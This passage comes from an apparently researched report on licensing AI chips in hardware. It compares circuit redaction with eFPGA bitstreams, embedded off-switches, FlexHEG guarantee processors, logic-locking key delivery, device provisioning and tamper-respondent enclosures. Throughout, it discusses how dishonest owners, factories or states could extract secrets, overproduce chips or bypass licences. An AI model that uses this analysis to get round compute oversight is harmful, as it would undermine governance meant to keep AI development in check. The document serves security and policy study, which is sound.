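or 0.5%. If the extra transistors were packed as densely as the rest, they would cover about 4 of the H100's 814 square millimetres. The sum leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences around the chip, and nobody has built a working prototype to measure.

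This design weakens the best argument for redaction, which is that a circuit that only answers yes or no can be bypassed. An owner has to bypass Petrie's check thousands of times on every chip. The transistors that enforce the licence sit beside the ones that do the useful work, so a clumsy edit breaks the chip. Petrie aims to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and the main adversary in the design is a secret project with a budget of around a billion dollars. Withstanding a state that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal. Ansari points out a weakness, which is that the blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no common barrier around them.

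The main design stores no secret on the chip, but Petrie also describes variants that do, in case someone breaks the signature method. In one, a block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the nonce selects. A hundred licences would expose at most 5,000 bits, so an eavesdropper who had collected them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence and would have to guess the rest. There are 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possibilities, and trying them all would take just over a year if the block took a second to check each guess. These variants give the owner a secret worth extracting, but Petrie advises giving every block a different secret, so that extracting one doesn't unlock the other blocks.

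### A second processor to supervise the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate arrangement called FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller, simpler "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can inspect what goes in and out. For instance, it can sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing power to train, without revealing anything else about the model.

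It can also enforce rules, such as a licence requirement. Because the guarantee processor can monitor what the chip is working on, the authority could require a licence only for very large training runs. A licence could require signatures from several governments. When the licence expired, the chip could return to a baseline set of rules that always permits small jobs and certain approved ones. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights, because it limits what the authority can take away from an owner.

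All these schemes rely on permission that expires, because the owner controls every message that reaches the chip and can block one that tells it to stop. If the chip instead stops unless the authority renews its permission, the owner can't keep it running by blocking messages.

FlexHEG needs secrets on the chip because the guarantee processor signs its statements with a private key, and anyone who extracted the key could sign false ones. The enclosure therefore has to erase the keys when it detects tampering, and it may also destroy the AI chip. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but the enclosure is also a single point of failure.

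Petrie and Aarne estimate that building all this into the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. A separate device would be quicker, but an owner could detach it more easily. They suggest a card in a spare slot or a replacement for the network card. Redaction would face the slower timetable of new chips, because the designer has to remove part of the circuit before the factory makes the chip.

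### A commercial precedent, and how ready the designs are

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a licensing system that was already on the market. Intel unveiled it in 2021 under the name Software Defined Silicon. According to TechSpot, it let owners of certain Xeon server processors pay to activate accelerators already built into their chips.

Intel seems to have dropped its pay-as-you-go chip licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the project's public code repository became read-only in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature, and suggests that its unpopularity is the likely reason. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that Ansari's April 2026 description of the product as commercially viable was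 out of date.

Intel On Demand shows that a large chipmaker can ship processors with parts that stay off until a licence arrives. It probably tells us more about how buyers would react than about security, since a customer who defeated it would only have saved a fee. Customers who disliked paying to unlock their own hardware could choose a different processor, and a licensing authority would have to make sure that buyers of AI chips could not do the same.

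Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" that it is plausible but has no working prototype. A "speculative" mechanism is a concept with no clear path to a product. These are the ratings that bear on licensing:

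| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Licences that build on the security features of existing chips | Near-term |
| Licences that can withstand a state with physical access to the chip | Requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
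| Training runs that several parties must approve | Speculative |

The rating for remote disablement is split because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority can turn off, and better engineering won't remove that objection. Proposals to share this power among several countries exist only in outline. Redaction would face the same objection, because whoever holds the bitstream decides whether the chips work.

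Ansari does not rate redaction. The components are mature, since companies already sell eFPGAs and researchers have redacted small processors. But redaction would probably count as speculative on this scale as a means of licensing, because nobody has described how that would work.

### Redaction beside the licence designs

The table compares the designs as described in their papers. The last column refers to ordinary redaction, in which all chips of the same design use the same bitstream.

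| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret on the chip | None for checking a licence, but a device key if the chip must prove its condition | None in the main design | Keys for signing and encryption | The bitstream |
| Counts use | Yes, in clock cycles | Yes, in operations | Yes, in several ways | No |
| Permission expires | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rules require it | No |
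| Can be added to chips already sold | Yes, with the chipmaker's help | No | Partly | No |
| Outsiders can check the circuit | With difficulty, if the chip is proprietary | Yes, by examining sample chips | Yes, because the design is open | Not the hidden part |

The lack of expiry is the most serious gap for a licensing authority. A bitstream completes a circuit but contains no expiry date or usage limit, so it works for five years as well as for an hour. The fabric loses its contents when the power goes off, but an owner who has kept a copy of the bitstream can load it again. Das and colleagues list one redaction scheme, SOAR, as having a key that changes, so a redacted chip need not depend on one fixed secret. But SOAR is meant to protect a design, and a changing key doesn't measure how much work a chip has done. An authority could also add a meter and signed licences to a redacted chip.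 The licences would then limit use, and redaction would be an extra obstacle to bypassing them.

An attack on redaction also takes less work per chip as the number of chips grows. Suppose a laboratory needs a week to disable the off-switches on one chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips one at a time would take it 192 years. If the same laboratory needed a year to read the bitstream out of a redacted chip, it could then unlock all 10,000 at once. These times are invented, but the comparison holds for any realistic figures as long as the chips share a bitstream. Petrie's main aim is to stop people unlocking chips in large numbers, and ordinary redaction is weakest against that.

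Auditing matters because buyers, such as foreign governments, will want to know that the licensing circuit can't spy on their work or sabotage it. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the published design. On a redacted chip, inspectors would find a fabric that could become almost any circuit of the right size. Buyers would have to load a secret configuration into their own machines and trust the authority's account of what it did. The authority could show the configuration to auditors in confidence, but then more people would know the secret.

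Petrie and Aarne suggest using the same kind of hardware, an FPGA, for part of the guarantee processor because its configuration can be published for anyone to inspect. Its regular structure may also make physical changes easier to spot, and engineers can load different but equivalent versions of a circuit to hinder anyone who has hidden a malicious alteration in the silicon. These benefits all require a public configuration, so they are incompatible with redaction, which requires a secret one.

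### A different attacker

The two approaches differ mainly because their designers distrust different people. A company that redacts its chip distrusts the factory and wants only to prevent anyone from copying the design or selling extra chips. It sells the finished chips with the bitstream loaded and is content for customers to run them indefinitely. A licensing authority may trust the factory, but it distrusts some buyers and wants to be able to stop them using chips they already have.

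Researchers who test redaction give the attacker a working chip, as a dishonest buyer would have, but that attacker is trying to discover the hidden design. An AI chip's owner who wants to avoid a licence needs only a copy of the bitstream that the chip will load, and doesn't have to understand the design.

Redaction is much stronger before activation. If a factory secretly makes a thousand extra chips, or a thief steals a shipment on its way to the company that activates it, those chips are incomplete. Neither the factory nor the thief can use them without the bitstream or some other way to replace the missing part.

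Off-switches also protect against the use of stolen chips, because every block starts with an allowance of zero. They protect less against a dishonest factory, which could use the complete plans to produce a separate batch without working off-switches. Petrie proposes examining a sample of the finished chips, but this would not catch a batch that the factory never submitted. A factory making redacted chips lacks part of the plans, so it would first have to design a replacement for the missing part. This could matter to an authority worried about a hostile state, since Petrie's more ambitious threat model includes states that take part in designing and manufacturing the chips.

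Redaction would also close a gap in any scheme that adds the licensing hardware after chips leave the factory. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone could divert some chips before they receive a guarantee processor. Those chips would work normally, whereas redacted chips diverted at the same stage would not.

Redaction stops protecting a chip once someone loads the bitstream. The Malaysian shell company, for example, passed an inspection before its chips went to China. If the authority had activated redacted chips at that inspection, the smuggler would have had the bitstream before the chips moved. Licensed chips would have stopped when their allowance ran out, unless the shell company kept applying for new licences in its own name. Petrie acknowledges that a smuggler could do this, and relies on random inspections to discover that the chips are gone. An expiring licence doesn't reveal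 where a chip is, but the authority can ask each time the holder applies for a new one.

### The nearest published work

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to license AI computing by redaction. None of Ansari's 20 mechanisms uses it, and work on redaction is mostly about protecting designs. Several papers on either licensing or redaction come close.

*REDACTOR* (2025) applies redaction to an AI accelerator, though for the usual purpose of securing the design. The accelerator runs convolutional neural networks, which are often used to recognise images. As Bhandari and colleagues suggested for other chips, the method hides a module that strongly affects the outputs, so that a wrong bitstream corrupts them. The designers try replacing this module with fabrics of different sizes and architectures. The resulting chip is at least as close to a licensed AI chip as the small accelerator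 that Kamali and colleagues redacted. But the scheme only distinguishes authorised users from unauthorised ones, and has no way to make an authorised user's permission expire.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting reconfigurable logic into AI chips for licensing and other mechanisms, but they don't suggest withholding its contents. Their aim is to make chips differ from one another. If makers built important parts of the chips from reconfigurable fabric and varied the configuration, an attacker who learned to defeat one version could use the method on only a fraction of all chips. This would limit the damage from an attack even if every configuration were public. They add that the approach is possible only if performance allows, which is a real constraint given how much redaction slowed the processors in published tests.

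*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for protecting AI models from theft, comes closest to treating a locked chip as a licence. It locks a model so that it works properly only on an accelerator containing the right key, and the paper describes such an accelerator as a licence to use the owner's models.

The lock sits in one layer of the model. Large language models contain layers that expand a list of numbers X into a longer list and then shrink it again. Such a layer computes

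Y = σ(X W<sub>up</sub>) W<sub>down</sub>

where W<sub>up</sub> and W<sub>down</sub> are tables of learned weights and σ is a simple function applied to each number in the longer list. *LLA* introduces a secret shuffle K, which rearranges some of those numbers. The model's owner releases K<sup>T</sup>W<sub>down</sub> in place of W<sub>down</sub>, where K<sup>T</sup> is the reverse shuffle, and a small circuit in the accelerator applies K to the longer list:

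Y = σ(X W<sub>up</sub>) K (K<sup>T</sup> W<sub>down</sub>)

K followed by K<sup>T</sup> changes nothing, so the layer gives the right answer. Without the key, the numbers are multiplied by the wrong weights and the model's output deteriorates badly. Li and colleagues shuffle the numbers that matter most to the output. They add another transformation to spread the effect evenly over the key. Otherwise, an attacker could recover most of the model's ability by finding a few important bits. They report that a key of 7,168 bits adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

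This is logic locking applied to AI hardware, and Li and colleagues mention that an eFPGA could do the shuffling and an FPGA bitstream could hold the key. But the lock protects only the model, so an accelerator without the key can still run any unlocked model or train a new one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar restriction as public policy. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training so that only authorised chips could run it. The paper presents this as a way to delay or control a model's release, and acknowledges that it wouldn't prevent misuse by the organisation that trained the model.

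Li and colleagues treat users, not just the factory, as possible attackers. However, they assume that nobody can read or probe the key inside the accelerator, and leave its protection to tamper-proof memory or a similar component. Their tests therefore measure how well *LLA* resists attempts to work out the key. Most tests of redaction measure the same kind of resistance.

Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure whose physical properties generate a key, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. This would disable the AI chip only if the key decrypted something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware or the calibration settings for its circuits. Withholding the firmware in this way is a software version of redaction. They doubt that it would stop a sophisticated adversary, who could unlock every device after obtaining the firmware once, perhaps from one dishonest employee of the chipmaker.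 A bitstream common to every chip could leak in the same way, without anyone opening a chip.

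## Getting the secret from the authority to the right chip

The number of chances for such a leak depends on who handles the bitstream between the computer that compiles it and the chip that uses it. Researchers who study redaction say little about this transfer. Bhandari and colleagues, for example, simply have legitimate end-users load the bitstream after manufacture. A licensing authority would have to decide where the loading happens, who does it, and how to verify that a chip is genuine. The literature on logic locking has more detailed answers, because a company that locks its chips also has to get a key into each one without revealing it to the factory.

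### One key for every chip, or one for each

*A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022) sorts published schemes by how they handle keys. It distinguishes the internal key, which the locked circuit uses, from the chip key, which someone sends to the chip to unlock it. In most schemes the two keys are identical, and every chip of a design has the same key. A few schemes give each chip a different chip key and add a circuit called a key preprocessor, which derives the same internal key on every chip.

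| Arrangement | Key that someone sends to the chip | Key that the locked circuit uses | Published schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking alone | Same for every chip | Same for every chip | Nearly all |
| Locking with a key preprocessor | Different for each chip | Same for every chip | EPIC, logic encryption cells |
| Individual locking | Different for each chip | Different for each chip | CLIP |

CLIP comes closest to giving each chip a secret that is useless on other chips. It measures small manufacturing differences between transistors, which determine the key a particular chip needs. The designer can't predict this key and has to find it by testing each finished chip. The CLIP paper acknowledges that someone dishonest could find it the same way.

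Ordinary redaction belongs in the top row, with the bitstream as the key, because the factory prints every chip of a design from the same set of masks. One disclosure therefore affects every chip of that design, and it can happen without any laboratory work. *Keynote*, a survey of logic locking by Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, describes a customer who receives the common key and passes it to the factory, which then unlocks extra chips it has made.

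Engels and colleagues focused mainly on this kind of overproduction. They conclude that existing locking schemes, with or without a key preprocessor, would not stop a determined dishonest factory. Locking does stop weaker attackers, such as a thief who intercepts the plans but has no chip to examine. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not unlock a real product, but the argument rests on features the schemes share. The internal key has to stay in the chip's memory cells while the chip runs, and the factory builds the circuit that is supposed to make each chip's key different.

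This weakens the case for redaction, which looked strongest against a dishonest factory. Once the factory has an activated chip, much the same argument applies to a bitstream as to a shorter key. Engels and colleagues accept that a major foundry would probably not risk its reputation and contracts by stealing from customers, and they think locking would stop a single rogue employee. A licensing authority would have more reason to worry about a government that could give the factory orders.

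### How EPIC delivers a key

The locking scheme that Roy and colleagues published in 2008 already included a way to send each chip a different key. They named it EPIC, for "ending piracy of integrated circuits". TechNewsWorld reported at the time that each chip would contact the patent owner over an ordinary phone line or internet connection before anyone could use it. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the exchange as follows:

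1. The designer locks the circuit with a common key, and builds their own public key into the chip.
2. When the chip first powers up, it generates a random number and uses it to make a key pair of its own. The private key stays inside the chip.
3. The factory reads out the chip's public key and sends it to the designer.
4. The designer encrypts the common key with the chip's public key and signs the result.
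5. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the common key with its private key, and starts to work.

Encryption prevents anyone who intercepts the message from reading the common key or using the message on another chip. But anyone can encrypt with a public key, so someone who had already learned the common key could otherwise prepare messages for any number of chips. The signature prevents this, because only the designer can sign. Plaza and Markov, in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking*, point out that an EPIC chip offers no way to enter the common key directly, so finding the key is not enough to unlock the chip.

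An authority could deliver a bitstream in the same way. A leaked bitstream would then do less damage than if chips loaded any bitstream they were given, because an owner would still have to get each chip to accept it. This restores some of the per-chip work that ordinary redaction lacks. But the remaining protection is a signature check, which Engels and colleagues note always ends in a decision to accept or reject. Redaction was attractive because it didn't depend on such a decision. Once the common bitstream leaks, a redacted chip is probably no harder to unlock than a chip with a single licence check built into its hardware.

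The designer also needs to know that the public key in step 3 came from a real chip. If it came from an ordinary computer, the computer's owner would have the matching private key and could read the common key in the reply. In EPIC, the designer relies on the factory for this assurance, even though the scheme is meant to guard against the factory.

According to Engels and colleagues, Maes and colleagues showed in 2009 that a mistake in the original EPIC protocol let an attacker retrieve the locking key, and Roy's team published a corrected version in 2010. EPIC was a research proposal, so there were no chips to recall. An authority that found a similar mistake after selling 100,000 chips could not correct the parts of the protocol fixed in silicon.

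### Testing a chip that doesn't work yet

Factories test every chip, since some always have defects. A locked chip gives wrong answers even when nothing is wrong with it, so the obvious course is to unlock it first. Plaza and Markov say that EPIC required this, and that activation would most likely happen at the factory. (Chakraborty and colleagues' later account has the factory test the chips without the key.)

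Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, explain why it is a mistake to unlock chips before testing them. If a designer orders 100,000 working chips and sends a separate key for each one, the factory could report that 10,000 good chips failed their tests, ask for 10,000 more keys, and sell the supposed failures. The request would seem reasonable because large chips often have defects. Petrie's off-switches are also meant to prevent anyone from collecting 10,000 unlocked chips.

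Their solution keeps the chips locked during testing and lets only the designer interpret the results. Each chip generates a random number, uses it to lock its functions and scramble its test outputs, and encrypts the number so that only the designer can read it. The factory tests all the chips and sends the scrambled results to the designer in one batch. The designer works out what a good chip should have produced for each random number, and tells the factory which chips passed.

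The chips then go to an assembly plant for packaging and a second test. Before this test, the designer sends a new random number that changes the scrambling, so the plant can't just resend the factory's results. The designer then issues a different unlocking key for each chip that passes, which lets it control how many chips will ever work. In an earlier version, Secure Split-Test, the factory had to wait for a message from the designer while testing each chip. Rahman and colleagues' version needs only one batch of results from each site.

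Testing before activation also helps protect the key. UNSW's *Week 8*, a set of lecture notes on logic locking, explains that test data prepared with the correct key can contain clues to it. Plaza and Markov recovered keys from test responses in simulation and concluded that nobody should activate chips at the factory. They propose locks that don't change the results of standard tests but still disrupt the chip's normal operation. *LL-ATPG* instead tests chips with dummy "valet" keys. It reports high test coverage without the factory seeing the real key, though it says that with earlier methods, testing before or after activation costs money, misses faults or creates security problems.

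Dummy keys should work well for redacted chips. A company that sells FPGAs doesn't know what its customers will load into them, so it has to test the fabric with its own configurations. A factory could test a redacted chip in the same way, but a connection that is too slow only when the real module is running might go unnoticed until activation. An AI chip's price depends on its speed, so someone would probably have to test the chip again with the real bitstream.

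### Choosing where to activate

An authority could activate chips at any of four places. The later it does so, the longer a stolen chip remains incomplete.

| Place | Advantage for the authority | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | No extra handling | The factory has working chips to study or sell |
| Test and packaging site | Chips damaged in packaging never receive a key | Another company handles the secret or the working chips |
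| Trusted facility | The authority's own staff load the secret | Every chip has to pass through the facility |
| Customer's data centre | Chips diverted on the way remain incomplete | The customer may be the party the authority distrusts |

Diversion is possible at many points. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery may give as many as ten parties access to a chip. Stacked designs, in which several pieces of silicon share one package, add more opportunities for diversion. Leading AI chips already share a package with stacks of memory. *TREEHOUSE* (SLPSK, Ray and Bhunia, 2023) warns that the unusual supply chain for stacked designs makes them harder to test and to trust. The locked parts can come from different vendors and factories, each with its own secrets to install.

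Activation in the customer's data centre therefore fits the authority's purpose best. But the customer then carries the secret to the chip, so the authority has to encrypt the secret in a way that only that chip can decrypt. This requires the chip to have a device key before it leaves a place the authority trusts.

Ordinary FPGA security divides the work this way. *ShEF* (2021) describes the usual practice with Xilinx and Intel FPGAs, in which a developer with secure physical access installs the keys, sends the device somewhere less secure, and can then send it encrypted bitstreams. Microchip's *Bitstream Initialization* describes a similar process for the company's FPGAs. The first programming session installs the user's keys and disables the factory defaults, and later updates can take place in an untrusted environment. For a licensing authority, this would mean installing the device key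 early and sending the bitstream later.

### Giving each chip an identity

*PROTECTS* (2023) defines provisioning as binding secrets to each chip during testing, and warns that a mistake at this stage can compromise the chip once it is in use or let people clone it. Testing usually happens at a factory or a separate company's plant, so an authority that provisions chips there has to protect its secrets from the people running the test machines.

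OpenTitan, an open-source project to design security chips, has published a detailed procedure for this, *Device Provisioning*. It assumes that neither the factory nor the company that packages and tests the chips can keep a secret. A server on the factory floor therefore has its own hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. On the factory floor, the procedure trusts only the HSM and the chip with secrets. Wafers travel between the two companies in a locked state.

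The server can generate a device's secrets and send them to the chip in encrypted form. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own secrets, and the server signs a certificate confirming that the corresponding public key belongs to a genuine device. The certificate goes into an online registry, where the chip's later owner can look it up. It would fill the gap in EPIC by letting an authority check that a public key came from a real chip before sending anything to it.

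But the server first has to recognise a genuine chip, and OpenTitan's method for this assumes that the factory and the test company don't collude. That assumption is weaker for AI chips than for many others, because a single company may do much of the work that OpenTitan divides between two. TSMC, for example, packages many of the AI chips it makes.

A design can also reintroduce secrets that all chips share. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, which covers another open security design, a chip moves through its life stages in one direction only, and some of the moves require a password-like token. Fuses on the chip hold all of these tokens except one, which is a constant in the design and so is the same on every chip. That token unlocks only an early stage of manufacture, so sharing it may do little harm.

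*The Curious Case of Trusted IC Provisioning in Untrusted Testing Facilities* (2021) finds that existing defences are inadequate when chips are provisioned at untrusted sites, both those that authenticate chips and those that disguise the design. It also warns about collusion between test sites and factories. *PROTECTS* says that existing methods do not scale to the threats that arise when neither the factory nor the test site is trusted. Both papers are about protecting companies' secrets, but a licensing authority would be worse off than a company, because everything it later sends to a chip depends on the device key.

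The authority could pay a specialist firm to install device keys somewhere secure. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) considers a similar proposal for rented FPGAs, in which a trusted third party gives each device a secret key before it goes to the cloud company. The survey objects that customers who didn't trust the cloud company would have to trust the third party instead.

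### Keeping the bitstream between restarts

A redacted chip needs its bitstream loaded every time it starts. The authority could send it each time, but a data centre might have to restart thousands of chips after a power failure, and its operator would not want to wait for the authority's server. The alternative is to store the bitstream at the data centre.

Chakraborty and colleagues recommend storing a locking key in tamper-resistant memory on the chip, because an attacker can listen to the wires between a chip and a separate memory. They say commercial tamper-resistant memories hold at least a few kilobytes, far more than the few hundred bits a locking key needs. The largest bitstream among Bhandari and colleagues' 105 fabrics was 25,305 bits, or about 3.2 kilobytes, so it might fit too. A commercial block would need more. For example, a block with a thousand four-input tables would need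 16,000 bits for the tables, and about 70,000 bits (9 kilobytes) in total if the wiring takes the same share of the bitstream as in Bhandari and colleagues' smallest fabric.

FPGA makers avoid the problem by protecting a short key instead of the whole bitstream. *BOLT* (2025), which uses an FPGA to build a secure data store, describes the usual sequence. An encrypted and signed bitstream sits in ordinary memory outside the FPGA, so anyone who copies that memory gets only the encrypted version. At each start, the FPGA reads the bitstream, checks its signature against a public key in the FPGA's fuses, and decrypts it with a secret key also stored there. Some devices keep their keys in battery-powered memory instead.

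How much this helps depends on which chips share a secret key. Microchip's *User Encryption Keys (UEK1 and UEK2)* describes FPGAs that can each hold two keys, and gives the example of a project in which one key is common to every chip and the other is different in each. A file encrypted with the common key works in all of the project's chips, while a file encrypted with a chip's own key works only in that chip.

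The standard way to protect a secret common to many chips is to encrypt each chip's copy with that chip's device key. This protects every copy of the bitstream between the authority and the chip. A dishonest courier, someone who hacked a server, or a thief who took the memory chip from a circuit board would have a file that no other AI chip could use. But every chip decrypts its own file into the same bitstream, so anyone who sees the decrypted bitstream, whether at the authority or inside a chip, learns the configuration withheld from all the other chips.

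### What eFPGA suppliers offer

Companies that sell eFPGAs already offer most of these protections. The following are the vendors' own descriptions of their products.

Achronix's *Maximize Hardware Assurance Using Embedded FPGAs* (2021) says that its Speedcore blocks check a signature before decrypting a configuration. They then use AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and detects changes to it, with keys that change from one part of the configuration to the next. These keys derive from a secret key that is stored in fuses in encrypted form. Achronix also uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing variations instead of storing it. The company calls the result "tamperproof".

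Flex Logix has combined its eFPGA with a PUF from Intrinsic ID. According to Pell's *Flex Logix, Intrinsic ID team on eFPGA security*, the companies claim that nobody can read the bitstream or copy it to another device, because the key that protects it is never stored. They also say that a chip can generate its key at any point in the supply chain without outside equipment. An authority would then not have to inject keys at the factory, but it would still have to find out which key belonged to which chip.

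QuickLogic's *Secure Your Future with Proven eFPGA Solutions* also describes AES-GCM and a PUF. The PUF protects the bitstream's encryption keys, so customers can store the keys in any permanent memory. For users who worry about the first delivery of a key, Microchip's *Initial Key Loading* describes a method in which the FPGA and the programming equipment agree on a temporary secret that is different for each chip and session and exists only while the key is being loaded.

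These products mostly protect the key that decrypts the bitstream. COTS Journal's *Taking eFPGA Security to the Next Level* explains that with this kind of PUF, the key is in the chip for only a very short time. But the decrypted bitstream stays in the fabric while the chip is running, which can be months for an AI chip. The claim that nobody can read the bitstream is therefore much stronger for the stored file than for a running chip.

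Bitstreams also have to be maintained for longer than the industry usually expects. QuickLogic's *Accreditation Without Compromise* is written for defence customers, who ask whether they will still be able to produce a bitstream in 30 years. It recommends archiving the exact versions of the software that compiled each bitstream, and warns that an eFPGA supplier's technology can become unavailable to outsiders after a takeover, as it says happened in 2024. QuickLogic sells a competing product, but a licensing authority would have the same problem over the shorter life of an AI chip. To be able to correct a fault in the hidden module, the authority would have to keep the original design and tools as well as the bitstream, and all of them would be worth stealing.

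### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose an authority licenses 100,000 redacted chips of one design. If it relies only on a shared bitstream, it delivers the same secret file to every chip. This is simple, but anyone who obtains the file can use it on all of them.

Device keys make copied files useless on other chips, but someone has to generate 100,000 keys, record which chip has which, and prepare 100,000 encrypted files. The keys would take up only 3.2 megabytes at 256 bits each, and the bitstreams 0.9 gigabytes at 9 kilobytes each. The work at the factory is more demanding. At ten seconds per chip, a single machine would need almost 12 days to provision them all, and if it recorded one key in a thousand wrongly, 100 expensive chips would be unable to read their bitstreams.

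*AgEncID* (2023) finds that encrypting a bitstream separately for every FPGA takes significant time and energy in cloud data centres, where operators also want to move work freely between devices. It proposes encrypting the bitstream once for a group of FPGAs, each of which decrypts it with its own key. An authority would then have to prepare fewer files, but each chip would still need a device key.

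How much the authority must keep secret depends on who generates the keys. If the authority generates ordinary secret keys and keeps copies, it must guard 100,000 keys as well as the bitstream, and a thief who stole its records could read every file it had sent. If each chip generates a key pair, the authority needs only the public keys. It doesn't have to hide those, but it must make sure nobody adds a false one to the list.

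| | Shared bitstream only | Secret device keys, with copies at the authority | Key pairs generated by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitstreams and device keys that the authority must keep secret | 1 | 100,001 | 1 |
| Device records that must be accurate | None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips that can use a file copied from one chip's storage | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Chips whose missing part is revealed if the plain bitstream leaks | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

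The table leaves out the signing key that the authority would need to stop people with a leaked bitstream from preparing their own files. The bottom row is the same in every column because device keys control only who can open the files, and all 100,000 files contain the same bitstream.

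## Keeping the secret inside a chip its owner controls

Most papers on logic locking assume that attackers can't read the decrypted secret inside a chip. They usually suppose that a trusted facility writes the key into unreadable, tamper-proof memory, so attackers have to work it out from the chip's behaviour.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues reject this assumption in *Defense-in-Depth* (2019). Manufacturers use microscopes and probes to find out why faulty chips failed, and the paper argues that a factory with the best of this equipment could extract a locking key. It adds that the locking literature had ignored buyers who can take a chip apart and reconstruct its design. A licensing authority would worry about these buyers most. O'Gara and colleagues say some of the equipment is getting cheaper.

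Better memory wouldn't solve the problem, because each time the chip starts, the key travels from memory along wires to registers beside the locked gates. It stays there unencrypted while the chip runs, as a bitstream does in its fabric.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that, after nearly a decade of research, no locking technique could withstand both physical attacks and attempts to work out the key. A single defence leaves the chip unprotected once someone gets past it, so they propose six independent layers that together would make every route of attack too expensive. The layers would protect the memory, the wires, the test circuitry and the circuits that deliver the key. Designers can also make different gates look alike under a microscope, but this makes the chip larger, slower and more power-hungry, and Rahman and colleagues don't think it removes the threat. Their proposal is a framework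 for future work, so there is no finished chip to test.

### What counts as tamper-proof

O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" only for measures that make tampering impossible for every attacker who matters. A tamper-resistant measure makes tampering too expensive for some of those attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure doesn't prevent tampering, but it lets an inspector detect an attempt quickly and cheaply. A tamper-respondent measure reacts to an attack it detects, for instance by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure.

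By these definitions, the memory in most locking papers is only assumed to be tamper-proof, and real products are tamper-resistant at best. The strongest products on sale are probably the cryptographic modules rated level 4, the top level of the American standard FIPS 140. Petrie and Aarne counted four of them in April 2025, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, and Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state.

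### Detecting an intrusion and erasing the keys

A tamper-respondent enclosure must detect an intrusion and respond before the intruder reaches the secret. Many designs use a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and a cut changes the reading. Another method sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and measures how they reflect, although Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. Extra sensors can detect abnormal temperature, voltage or radiation.

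When a reading leaves its normal range, the circuit erases the secrets. Some commercial HSMs already do this. A redacted chip would have to both erase its device key and clear the fabric. The encrypted bitstream in external memory would survive, but that chip could no longer decrypt it.

Erasing keys doesn't necessarily stop an ordinary AI chip from working. Petrie and colleagues describe an optional self-destruct mechanism for FlexHEG that could blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the chip. Redaction has a small advantage here because a redacted chip that loses its bitstream is incomplete until someone supplies another copy.

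Petrie and colleagues also keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. If a message could trigger them, a hacker who got into the system might destroy every chip in a data centre.

Sensors and erasure circuits need electricity, even in transit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries or capacitors, and a continuous power supply during shipping, much as some goods are kept refrigerated. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the FlexHEG idea, describes a circuit that would need power to hold back the self-destruct mechanism, so a loss of power would trigger it. An attacker would then gain nothing by cutting the power, but a flat battery would also destroy an honest owner's chip.

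### Enclosures that are their own key

A PUF enclosure avoids the need for a battery by not storing its key at all. The key comes from the enclosure itself:

1. When the device starts, a circuit measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's walls. Small manufacturing variations make these properties different in every enclosure.
2. The circuit turns the measurements into a key.
3. The key decrypts whatever the designer wants to protect, which in a redacted chip could be the bitstream.
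4. The circuit then switches to monitoring the mesh. If it detects an intrusion, it deletes the key and the decrypted data.
5. If someone opens the enclosure while the power is off, the mesh no longer gives the same measurements, and the circuit can't recreate the key at the next start.

Most PUFs do not work like this. The common kind, an SRAM PUF, derives its key from a block of ordinary memory cells on the chip. Each cell tends to settle on 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the resulting pattern differs from chip to chip. Cutting into another part of the chip does not change those cells, so an SRAM PUF gives the rest of the chip no protection against tampering, as O'Gara and colleagues stress. The PUFs that eFPGA suppliers advertise are also circuits on the chip, not enclosures around it.

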